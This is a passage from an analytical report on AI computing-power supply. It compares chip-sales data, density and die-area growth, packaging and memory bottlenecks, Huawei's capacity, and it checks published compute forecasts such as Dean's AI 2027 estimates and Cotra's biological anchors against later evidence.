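| 2026 | 15.6 | 2.5× | 25.6 | 2.6× |

The last row matches the 2.6-fold growth in total 8-bit computing power that Li found over the latest year, when capacity to run AI agents grew even faster. If sales in 2027 were no higher than in 2026, the stock in the model would still grow 1.6-fold.

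Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

The latest published total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 33 million by the end of September. The difference between the March total and January's 15 million is a poor measure of growth, because Epoch AI raised its TPU figures and cut its Trainium2 figures in between.

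### More chips and better chips

Sales of computing power can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip does more. The second part splits again into larger dies and denser ones:

**computing power sold = number of chips × die area per chip × operations per second per mm²**

For Google's TPUs, the published figures allow only the first split, between more chips and better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so computing power per chip rose by about 21% (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21). On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for 72% of the growth and better chips for 28%.

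The average TPU shipped in that quarter had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, slightly more than a TPU v7. The difference could come from rounding or from a newer model. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i during the quarter. The 21% reflects a change in the mix of products shipped, not a rate of technical progress, so compounding it over four quarters would be misleading. It also can't be divided between die area and compute density without die areas for all the models.

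Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 174,000 chips in the last quarter of 2022, mostly A100s and their Chinese variant, with the combined computing power of 77,000 H100s. A year later, it sold 466,000 chips with the combined computing power of 450,000 H100s. The number of chips rose 2.7-fold and computing power per chip rose 2.2-fold. Nearly all the gain per chip came from more computing power per unit of die area, because A100 and H100 dies are about the same size.

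NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to a company disclosure cited by You et al. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 is worth 2.3 H100s and a B300 is worth 2.5, so the Blackwells had 1.7 to 1.9 times the total computing power of the Hoppers even though there were fewer of them. Most of the gain per chip came from using two dies in each GPU instead of one.

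| Comparison | Number of chips | Die area per chip | Density (8-bit) | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 2.7× | about 1× | 2.2× | 5.8× |
| NVIDIA, all Hoppers to all Blackwells | 0.75× | 2× | 1.2× to 1.3× | 1.7× to 1.9× |
| Google's TPUs, Q2 to Q3 2026 | 1.65× | 1.21× with density | 1.21× with area | 2× |

The second row compares Hoppers, which NVIDIA had sold for about three years, with Blackwells, which it had sold for about one. Its yearly output of computing power therefore grew much more than 1.9-fold. Counting chips alone would badly understate that growth, and so would multiplying the count by the gain in density, because that leaves out the second die in each Blackwell.

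### What limited production in 2025

In March 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of which input had limited AI chip production in 2025. It covers three inputs: logic dies, HBM, and CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that mounts dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. For each input, Epoch calculated the share of world supply that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used.

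The amount used comes from the chip sales dataset. The researchers multiplied the number of chips by the die area, memory and packaging that each one needs, and allowed for defective parts. For NVIDIA and AMD they also added unsold stock, which takes up supply before it appears in sales. Each supply figure comes from a different source:

| Input | How Epoch AI estimated world supply | Supply for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
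|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC's revenue ÷ wafer price, scaled up for other makers | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | Market size stated by Micron, a memory maker | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The supply windows start before January 2025 because a factory makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Ignoring these delays would overstate supply, since capacity was growing fast. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

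Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks. The four designers used only about 400,000 advanced logic wafers, so they could in principle have outbid makers of phone and laptop chips for more. They could not have done the same for packaging or HBM, because they were already using almost all of the supply.

AI chip designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS doesn't prove scarcity by itself, because hardly anyone else wants them and the share would be high even if the factories had capacity to spare. Other evidence makes a real shortage likely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that over the two years to the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. That is what one would expect if packaging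 was becoming easier to get and memory harder, though the chips' growing memory capacity would also have raised memory's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that logic, memory and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023.

If packaging and memory limited accelerator production in 2025, extra logic wafers would not have increased it. Denser dies could still have helped by providing more computing power in a package of the same size with the same memory. Doubling the density of every die sold that year would have doubled the theoretical computing power added worldwide. But much of the gain would have been useless for generating text, because chips mostly wait for data from memory during that work.

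In practice, new chips have come with more of everything. The table compares the B300's gain in 8-bit arithmetic over the H100, per unit of each input that might be scarce:

| Scarce input | B300's 8-bit rate relative to the H100's |
|---|---|
| Packages | 2.5× |
| Die area | 1.3× |
| Rated chip power | 1.3× |
| HBM capacity | 0.7× |

With a fixed supply of HBM, NVIDIA could have built 30% less peak computing power as B300s than as H100s, but 24% more than as H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each instead of the H100's 80. The 2.5-fold gain per package overstates the gain per CoWoS wafer, because a package with two dies and more memory takes up more of the wafer. A forecast that multiplied 2025's logic output by the gain in density would have relied on the only one of the three inputs (logic, memory and packaging) that had room to grow.

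Higher density also saves less money than the price of advanced wafers might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies have stayed at 13% to 14% of component spending. Doubling density to halve the silicon in each chip would therefore cut component costs by about 7%.

### Huawei and the Horinger data centre

Huawei can't buy the densest silicon or the best memory for its chips. US export controls limit it to manufacturing processes of the 5 to 7 nm class. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes the yields as poor, partly because large dies are hard to make without defects.

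Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, does about 76% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. At the 700 watts listed in Epoch AI's table, it performs 2.1 tera-operations per joule, compared with 2.8 for the H100 and 4.5 for the B200. The 910C combines two processor dies in one package, and each would have to be no larger than about 310 mm² to match the H100's compute density. SemiAnalysis describes much larger dies.

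Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China. You et al. estimated about 800,000, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. Their 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents is much narrower than the gap between the other two estimates.

One of Huawei's largest sites is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated its computing power from satellite images in several steps:

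1. They counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings and calculated that the units could remove the heat from 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. Reports put the area's rack occupancy at about 76%, which lowers the figure to 216 megawatts.
3. Moving fans and water vapour indicated that three of the buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives their power as 170 megawatts.
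4. They filled those buildings with the chips that Huawei had been selling four months before each one opened, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3% to 12% if we include only the uncertainty about Horinger. The images can be used to work out megawatts but not the type of chip, so the estimate partly depends on the same sales data as the world total and isn't an independent check on it.

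Low efficiency explains only a small part of the gap. Horinger's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Another site in Inner Mongolia with Ascend 910Cs needs 1.8, based on Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. A GB300 system needs about 1.0, based on OpenAI's figure for its total power. If Huawei could fill the same 170 megawatts with GB300s, Horinger would have about twice its present computing power, or 15% of Colossus 2's. The rest of the gap comes from the much larger amount of hardware at Colossus 2.

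China has abundant energy, so Huawei can tolerate inefficient chips if it can get enough of them. Huawei's scarcest input is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Low performance per chip would then limit Huawei more than it does today, and a denser die would help more. Huawei plans to make up for its older processes by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend designed that way is not due until 2030.

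## Forecasts that multiply chip area by density

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected the average new chip's performance per square millimetre to rise 1.35-fold a year and the total die area of new AI chips to rise 1.65-fold a year, and he multiplied these rates to estimate that the computing power produced each year would rise about 2.2-fold. Twenty months later, his forecast of the total stock looks accurate, but both growth rates look wrong.

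### The forecast year by year

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average density of new chips (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area produced (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New computing power (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

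The third row is the product of the first two, with some rounding. For 2025, silicon equal to 9 million H100 dies at 1.22 times the H100's density gives 10.98 million H100-equivalents. The average densities for 2023 and 2024 are below 1 because many chips sold in those years, such as the A100, were less dense than the H100.

Dean built the starting figures from NVIDIA's sales. He estimated that NVIDIA shipped 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and had about 60% of the market, which gives 2 million in total. He checked the 2024 figure of 5 million against spending. The world spent roughly $180 billion on AI chips that year and NVIDIA took in about $100 billion, so its share was again near 60%.

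To get the stock, he added each year's production to the 2 million H100-equivalents he assumed existed before 2023, which gives 105 million by the end of 2027. He also assumed that chips last about four years, which would remove about 4 million of the oldest and leave roughly 100 million.

Only the last column depends on the rest of the AI 2027 scenario. The 1.35-fold trend would bring density to 2.2 in 2027, but Dean raised it to 2.4 because he expected leading companies to use AI to design their own inference chips. Without that adjustment, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100-equivalents and the stock about 95 million.

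### How Dean derived the growth in density

The 1.35 comes from a historical trend by Epoch AI and matches the 35% annual growth it found in 32-bit performance per chip. That growth was close to the growth in density only because dies had barely grown up to 2023. Dean then checked the rate against his projection for Rubin, 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. After adjusting for Rubin's larger die, he got 2.5 times the density of the H100, or 1.36-fold growth a year over three years.

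The next table compares his expectations with NVIDIA's published dense 16-bit rates and the estimate of 1,600 mm² for the newer chips' dies.

| Step | Performance, forecast / actual | Die area, forecast / estimate | Density, forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 2.5× / 2.3× | 2× / 2× | 1.25× / 1.16× |
| B200 to Rubin | 2.4× / 1.8× | 1.2× / 1× | 2× / 1.8× |
| H100 to Rubin | 6× / 4× | 2.4× / 2× | 2.5× / 2.1× |

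Rubin's actual rate is 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the forecast was 50% too high. About half of the error came from expecting a larger die and half from expecting a denser one. Dean had attributed Rubin's gain over the B200 to a die 1.2 times as large, a factor of 1.7 from the move to TSMC's N3 process, and a factor of 1.1 from other improvements. Those factors multiply to 2.24, not 2.4, and would give a forecast of 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He noted that he had not yet included the further details of Rubin that NVIDIA announced in March 2025.

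The three years run from 2024, when the H100 was the standard chip, to 2027, when he expected Rubin to be the standard. That is the right interval for a forecast of production, although the two chips came out four years apart. The actual 2.1-fold gain is 1.27-fold a year over three years, or 1.2-fold a year over four.

The number format is a bigger problem. By TPP, which Dean uses to count H100-equivalents, the gain over the same three years is 4.5-fold, or 1.65-fold a year. The same pair of chips therefore gives a growth rate well below or well above his 1.35, depending on the number format.

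### How he derived the growth in area

Dean considered wafers, packaging and HBM separately, and let the scarcest one set the growth in area.

He estimated wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from its N5 and N3 processes by its wafer prices, which gave about 2.5 million wafers for 2023. At 28 working H100-sized dies per wafer, that was enough for 70 million dies, and AI chips used about 3% of that capacity. The 25 million dies in his forecast for 2027 would take 36% of the 2023 capacity, or about 20% if capacity grows 15% a year, as he expected. He concluded that wafer supply was very unlikely to limit production before 2028. After that, he expected it to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

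Packaging and HBM were the tighter limits. Manufacturers had reportedly expanded both 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean expected capacity to grow faster than that, doubling every year. He then divided this rate by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, and got about 1.65. His estimate is therefore mostly a judgement, and it is close to the manufacturers' own plans.

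The 1.2-fold discount also fits a change that Dean didn't mention, the increase in memory per unit of chip area. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM for 814 mm² of silicon, while Rubin has 288 gigabytes for about 1,600 mm². Memory per square millimetre therefore rose 1.8-fold, or about 1.2-fold a year over his three-year interval. If HBM production doubles every year but each square millimetre of logic needs 1.2 times as much HBM, manufacturers can equip only 1.67 times as much logic each year, even if the memory is no harder to make.

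### How the forecast has held up

| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 15 to 16 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 40 million | about 41 million, if recent growth continues |
| Annual growth in new computing power | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Growth in TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025 | 2×, before the discount | about 1.9× |
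| Area produced in 2025 (H100-sized dies) | 9 million | about 11 million |
| Average density of chips made in 2025 (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | about 0.9 |

The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If the stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's later total of 20.2 million for the end of March implies about 16 million at the end of December. Dean's 18 million is 13% to 20% higher than these figures.

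Part of that gap comes from different counting methods. Dean includes about 2 million H100-equivalents made before 2023, while Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies, and leave out smaller chip designers. The two also convert chips differently, so a million B300s count as 2.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's 8-bit rate and 3.8 million by Dean's TPP. Adjusting for both differences would bring Epoch AI's total close to 18 million, or possibly above it.

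The evidence so far agrees even more closely with Dean's forecast for 2026. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from its March level, it will reach about 41 million at the end of December, including about 25 million added this year, almost exactly as he forecast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that new computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than he expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone matched Dean's estimate of world production in 2023.

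Dean's forecasts of the two factors, area and density, look less accurate than his forecast of the total. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about 400,000 logic wafers, which at Dean's 28 dies per wafer would yield about 11 million H100-sized dies, compared with his forecast of 9 million. The true area was probably larger, because 28 is a low yield for a wafer with room for about 60 such dies. If the stock grew 2.7-fold during 2025, as in the simple model of slowing growth, about 10 million H100-equivalents were new. Spread over 11 million dies, that is an average density of 0.9 H100-equivalents per die.

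These figures are rough, partly because some of that silicon was still in unsold stock at the end of the year. But an average of 1.22 was hardly possible in 8-bit arithmetic, because the B200 has only 1.16 times the H100's density, the B300 has about 1.3 times, and companies were still buying many H100s, H200s and other chips. Dean seems to have overestimated density and underestimated area by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled out. Anyone who uses his method for later forecasts should correct both numbers, because the errors may not cancel out again.

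In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in the group's AI 2027 scenario, which they helped write. They judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted speed, and raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 after more data had come in. The figure is an average over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and AI's effect on research, so it should not be used to scale down the compute forecast.

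### Average density in a mixed fleet

Dean assumed that density would grow as fast for the average new chip as for NVIDIA's flagships, because NVIDIA's chips make up most of the market and other designers depend on the same TSMC processes. This is reasonable over a decade, but over two or three years average density depends mainly on how quickly buyers switch to the newest generation.

The average density also has to be weighted by area. Suppose manufacturers make one million Rubins, each with two H100-sized dies at 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit density, and three million single-die chips that match the H100 in size and density. The Rubins supply 9 million H100-equivalents and the other chips supply 3 million. That is 12 million from 5 million dies, so the area-weighted average density is 2.4 times the H100's. Averaging over chips instead gives 1.9, and multiplying that by 5 million dies would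 underestimate the total by about a fifth.

Dean forecasts an average density of 2.4 times the H100's for 2027. In 8-bit arithmetic or by TPP, production can reach that average if Rubin takes up 40% of the chip area made that year and the rest matches the H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin's density is only 2.1 times the H100's, so the average could not reach 2.4 even if every new chip were a Rubin. Whether his forecast of 60 million for 2027 proves right may therefore depend more on which conversion people use to check it than on what the factories produce.

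Installed chips have a lower average density than new ones. In Dean's table, the 58.5 million H100-sized dies produced from 2023 to 2027 provide 103 million H100-equivalents, an average of 1.76 per die. Multiplying the total number of dies by the 2027 average of 2.4 would overestimate the stock by 36%.

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that comparisons in FLOP/s become unreliable once a fleet includes very different chip designs. Multiplying chip area by density also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter for inference.

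### Retired chips

Ignoring retired chips, as Epoch AI does, or removing very few, as Dean does, is harmless only while production grows quickly. If production grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the share of all chips ever made that are more than four years old is 1/*g*⁴:

| Annual growth in production | Share of total output older than four years |
|---|---|
| 2.2× | 4% |
| 1.5× | 20% |
| 1.25× | 41% |

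A forecast that runs into the 2030s and projects slower growth therefore needs an explicit assumption about chip retirement. Adding up production without subtracting retired chips would overstate the stock by more each year, and the error would be largest when the many chips made in the late 2020s wear out.

Companies may also retire chips that still work, depending on whether electricity or chips are scarcer. At rated power, Rubin does about 3.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100, so a company with a fixed supply of electricity would gain computing power by replacing its H100s if it could get enough Rubins. A company short of chips would keep its H100s running.

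### Which growth rate matters more

Small differences in the annual rates compound quickly. The table shows how many times larger annual production would be after four years, with the separate effect of each rate in brackets.

| Area growth per year | Density growth 1.2× (2.1×) | Density growth 1.35× (3.3×) | Density growth 1.5× (5.1×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× (2.4×) | 5.1× | 8.1× | 12.4× |
| 1.65× (7.4×) | 15.4× | 24.6× | 37.5× |

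Starting from Dean's 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, production in 2030 would be somewhere between 127 million and 940 million.

Growth in chip area is more uncertain than growth in density. Raising the annual growth factor for area from 1.25 to 1.65 triples production after four years, while raising the factor for density from 1.2 to 1.5 increases it 2.4-fold. The range for density is easier to narrow, because much of it comes from the choice of number format. From the H100's launch to Rubin's, density grew 20% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 46% a year in 8-bit. A forecaster who knows which format the workload needs can rule out one end of the range. Growth in area depends on how much TSMC and the memory makers invest, and on how much silicon phone and laptop makers give up.

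The high end of each range looks hard to sustain until 2030. On TSMC's roadmap, density rises about 1.5-fold from N3E to the A12 process of 2029, or 14% a year from 2026. Even the 1.2-fold rate would also require some improvement in chip design, and the 1.5-fold rate would require another change like the shift towards shorter number formats.

Wafer supply could limit the growth in chip area. If AI chips used 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, and their area grows 1.65-fold a year while wafer capacity grows 15%, their share would be 25% in 2027, 51% in 2029 and 73% in 2030. AI companies might outbid phone makers for that much, but not easily. Dean did not expect area to keep growing 1.65-fold a year beyond 2027. If it grows 1.65-fold for one more year and then 1.25-fold a year for three years, while density grows at his rate of 1.35-fold a year, production would rise 10.7-fold by 2030,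 less than half of the 24.6-fold increase in the table.

The slowdown would also make density matter more. If wafers replace packaging and HBM as the scarce input around 2029, every gain in density will add directly to total compute.

### Revisions and other supply-side forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its longer-range projection. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a European scenario, builds on the group's work and puts its 2025 estimate of AI's worldwide power use by 2030 at 435 gigawatts. An earlier draft of the forecast gives the group's updated figure as 300 gigawatts, about 31% less. Power use would have to grow 1.9-fold a year from the 62 gigawatts in Dean's table for 2027 to reach the original figure, and 1.7-fold a year to reach the new one.

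Europe 2031 extends the updated projection by a year, to 373 gigawatts in 2031. It forecasts that annual growth will fall from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest layers of advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

To check the total, they used the chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that the world would have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. These would be enough to produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI computing from 2026 onwards if used for nothing else, or 390 to 430 gigawatts at half that capacity. They estimated that about 30 gigawatts already existed at the start of 2026, so their forecast needs new chips for about 343 gigawatts, or 39% to 44% of what the machines could make.

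Enverus, an energy-data company, assumes a much smaller share. In a June 2026 report, it estimated that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV capacity in 2025 and would use about 30% in 2030, with most of the growth coming from new machines rather than capacity taken from other products. The 2025 figure is higher than Epoch AI's 12% of logic wafers, possibly because it includes memory and other chips for AI servers. If AI got only 30% of the capacity in Europe 2031's calculation, the new chips would need 234 to 261 gigawatts. With the existing 30 gigawatts, the total would be less than 300, well below the forecast of 373.

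| Forecast | Main limit on supply | AI's share of capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean (2025) | Packaging and HBM until 2027, then wafers | At most about 40% of N5 and N3 wafers by 2027 | 62 GW in total at the end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031 (2026) | EUV machines | 50% of EUV capacity as an upper bound | 373 GW in total in 2031 |
| Enverus (2026) | Packaging in the near term | About 30% of EUV capacity in 2030 | 25 GW of chips produced in 2030, range 18 to 35 |

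The last row gives output for a single year, so it can't be compared directly with the others. Enverus expects production to rise from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, or 1.54-fold a year. At a constant growth rate, production over those eight years would total about 69 gigawatts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the data centre gives roughly 140 gigawatts, less than half the AI Futures Project's updated figure.

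Enverus's forecast is probably too low for the early years. Steady growth from 1.2 gigawatts would give only about 6 gigawatts of chips by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI counted over 10. But the gap between the forecasts in 2030 comes mostly from different views about how much manufacturing capacity AI companies will take from other users. Dean and Europe 2031 allow for a large shift, while Enverus allows for a small one.

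All the forecasts in gigawatts also depend on an assumed number of watts per square millimetre, because a lithography machine's output is chip area, which has to be converted into electricity demand. The H100 draws about 0.86 watts per mm² and Rubin, at its assumed 1,800 watts, about 1.1. The same wafers would therefore account for 30% more gigawatts if made into Rubins than if made into H100s.

*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) summarises SemiAnalysis's model of 13 November, which cut forecast spending on accelerators by 28% for 2028 and 41% for 2029. Forecast silicon area fell far less, because most of the cut in spending came from lower prices. Forecast power demand fell by a third, with 60% of the reduction in 2030 due to lower expected wattage for future chips. A forecast based on area and density would have changed much less than one based on spending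 or gigawatts.

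## Forecasts that start from money or electricity

A forecast can also leave out the amount of silicon and instead multiply spending by performance per dollar, or available power by the number of operations a whole data centre performs per joule. Either ratio can grow much faster or slower than compute density.

### Performance per dollar

In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured how fast GPUs were becoming better value, in a study for Epoch AI. They merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each chip's ordinary 32-bit rate by its price. They also looked at some smaller groups:

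| GPUs | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
| Those with a 16-bit rate | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% |
| Those common in machine-learning research | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |

They recommended a doubling time of about 2.5 years, because the faster trend for machine-learning GPUs could reflect only that laboratories had started buying better ones. However, trends in 32-bit arithmetic are a poor guide to the chips AI companies buy today.

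Epoch AI published a more relevant estimate in August 2026. For each quarter, it calculates:

**performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

The data cover 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Calculated from only the first and last quarters, growth would be 40% a year.

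Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows how much of the growth came from bigger budgets and how much from better value:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips (2025 dollars) | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2× | 1.9× |
| Growth in computing power bought (by TPP) | | 3.8× | 3.1× |

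On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about 85% of the growth in 2024 but only 43% in 2025. A forecast made at the end of 2024 from recent growth in spending and price-performance would have got both badly wrong, although the errors would have partly cancelled out.

The 49% also depends on counting by TPP. By that measure, a GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, but in 16-bit arithmetic it offers only about 1.55 times as much. The prices cover the chip or module but not the rest of the server. Except for the H100 and H200, Epoch AI uses one fixed price per chip, so it misses later discounts.

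### Why margins matter

Price-performance and density are linked by the price of silicon in a finished chip:

**performance per dollar = compute density ÷ price per mm²**

From the H100 to the GB300, density by TPP rose 1.9-fold. Performance per dollar rose more, because the price per mm² implied by Epoch AI's figures fell from about $32 to $26.

The price per mm² includes the seller's margin, which can change without any change in the chip. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, it sells for $40,000 at a 75% gross margin and for $20,000 at 50%. Cutting the margin from 75% to 50% would therefore double performance per dollar without changing the chip's compute density.

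Google's TPU v6e is an extreme case. Its TPP is slightly lower than the H100's, but Epoch AI credits it with 5.9 times as much performance per dollar. Most of that gap arises because Epoch AI compares what Google pays its manufacturing partner for a TPU, about $4,100, with what customers pay NVIDIA for an H100, $26,000. No outside customer could have bought a v6e for $4,100, but that is the right figure for calculating how much compute Google can buy with its own budget.

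A shift between suppliers can look like technical progress. In the last quarter of 2025, moving a tenth of buyers' spending from GB300s to TPU v6e chips, priced at Google's cost, would have raised average performance per dollar by 15%. Margins can also rise. If packaging or HBM is scarce and every buyer doubles its budget, much of the extra money will go to higher prices, so multiplying the new budgets by the old performance per dollar will overestimate the compute they buy.

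### The hardware assumptions of Cotra and Davidson

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast built on spending and price-performance. She guessed how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set out her assumptions about money and hardware:

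- A dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. (This is her 2022 revision.)
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- The most expensive training run uses $1 billion of compute in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040.
- Spending eventually levels off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Multiplying these gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest affordable run in 2025. By 2040, spending would be 100 times as high and each dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, so the largest run could use 2.4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

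Her 2.5-year halving time, equivalent to 32% growth a year, matches the 2022 study almost exactly but is slower than the 49% since 2023. Over the 15 years to 2040, growth of 49% a year would cut the price of compute by a factor of about 400 instead of 64. The 49% figure is based on only three years of data, mostly from a single change of chip generation, which is too little to justify extending it to 2040.

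The starting level is a separate source of error, because FLOP per dollar counts all the computation a chip performs over its working life. In 2022 Cotra noted that her original forecast had assumed a chip two to three times slower than the newer A100, rental prices two to three times higher than large companies pay, and utilisation of a third when about half was achievable. Together, those corrections raise the starting level by a factor of 6 to 14, equivalent to six to nine years of progress at the growth rate she assumed.

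Her revised level has held up fairly well. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar found that an Epoch AI estimate had already passed it by 2023. A $42,000 GB300 running for four years at 40% of its 16-bit peak would deliver roughly 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, slightly below her figure. Training in eight bits could as much as double that, while server and electricity costs would lower it.

The same post compares Cotra's forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, who took part in a tournament in 2022. They expected the price of compute to halve only every 4.1 years and the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. By mid-2023, a run had already cost more than that. The superforecasters and Cotra disagreed over hardware partly because the tournament question was about retail prices, not what large companies pay.

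Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, replaces the fixed growth rate with semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on research effort and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the work, describes it as a simulation of hardware research, software research and rising spending on training. In such a model, price-performance improves faster if chip companies expand their research quickly enough, and more slowly if research budgets level off. This is more realistic than a constant rate, but it requires an estimate of how much progress each extra dollar of research buys, which a forecaster can't get from chip prices alone.

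According to the essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, while later estimates gave 200%. Few people check forecasts input by input in this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that independent institutions do so systematically for all influential compute-based models.

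### What one gigawatt runs

With all overheads included, a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB300s works out like this:

1. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) puts the power of a whole AI data centre at about 1.2 times that of its computing equipment. Of 1,000 megawatts, 833 reach the equipment.
2. Each GB300 draws 2.55 kilowatts with its share of the rest of the system, by OpenAI's figure. The site can run about 327,000 of them.
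3. At 2,500 tera-FLOP/s each, their combined 16-bit peak is 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
4. At 40% utilisation, they deliver 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The site therefore delivers 0.33 tera-FLOP per joule, while dividing the GB300's peak performance by its rated power gives 1.8. A forecaster who used the specification sheet would overestimate the site's compute per joule by a factor of more than five.

The next table repeats the first three steps for other chips. The H100 row uses Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 1,700 watts per chip, including all overheads. The Rubin rows use NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts, with and without the 40% that its power-management system can add.

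| Chip | Site power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
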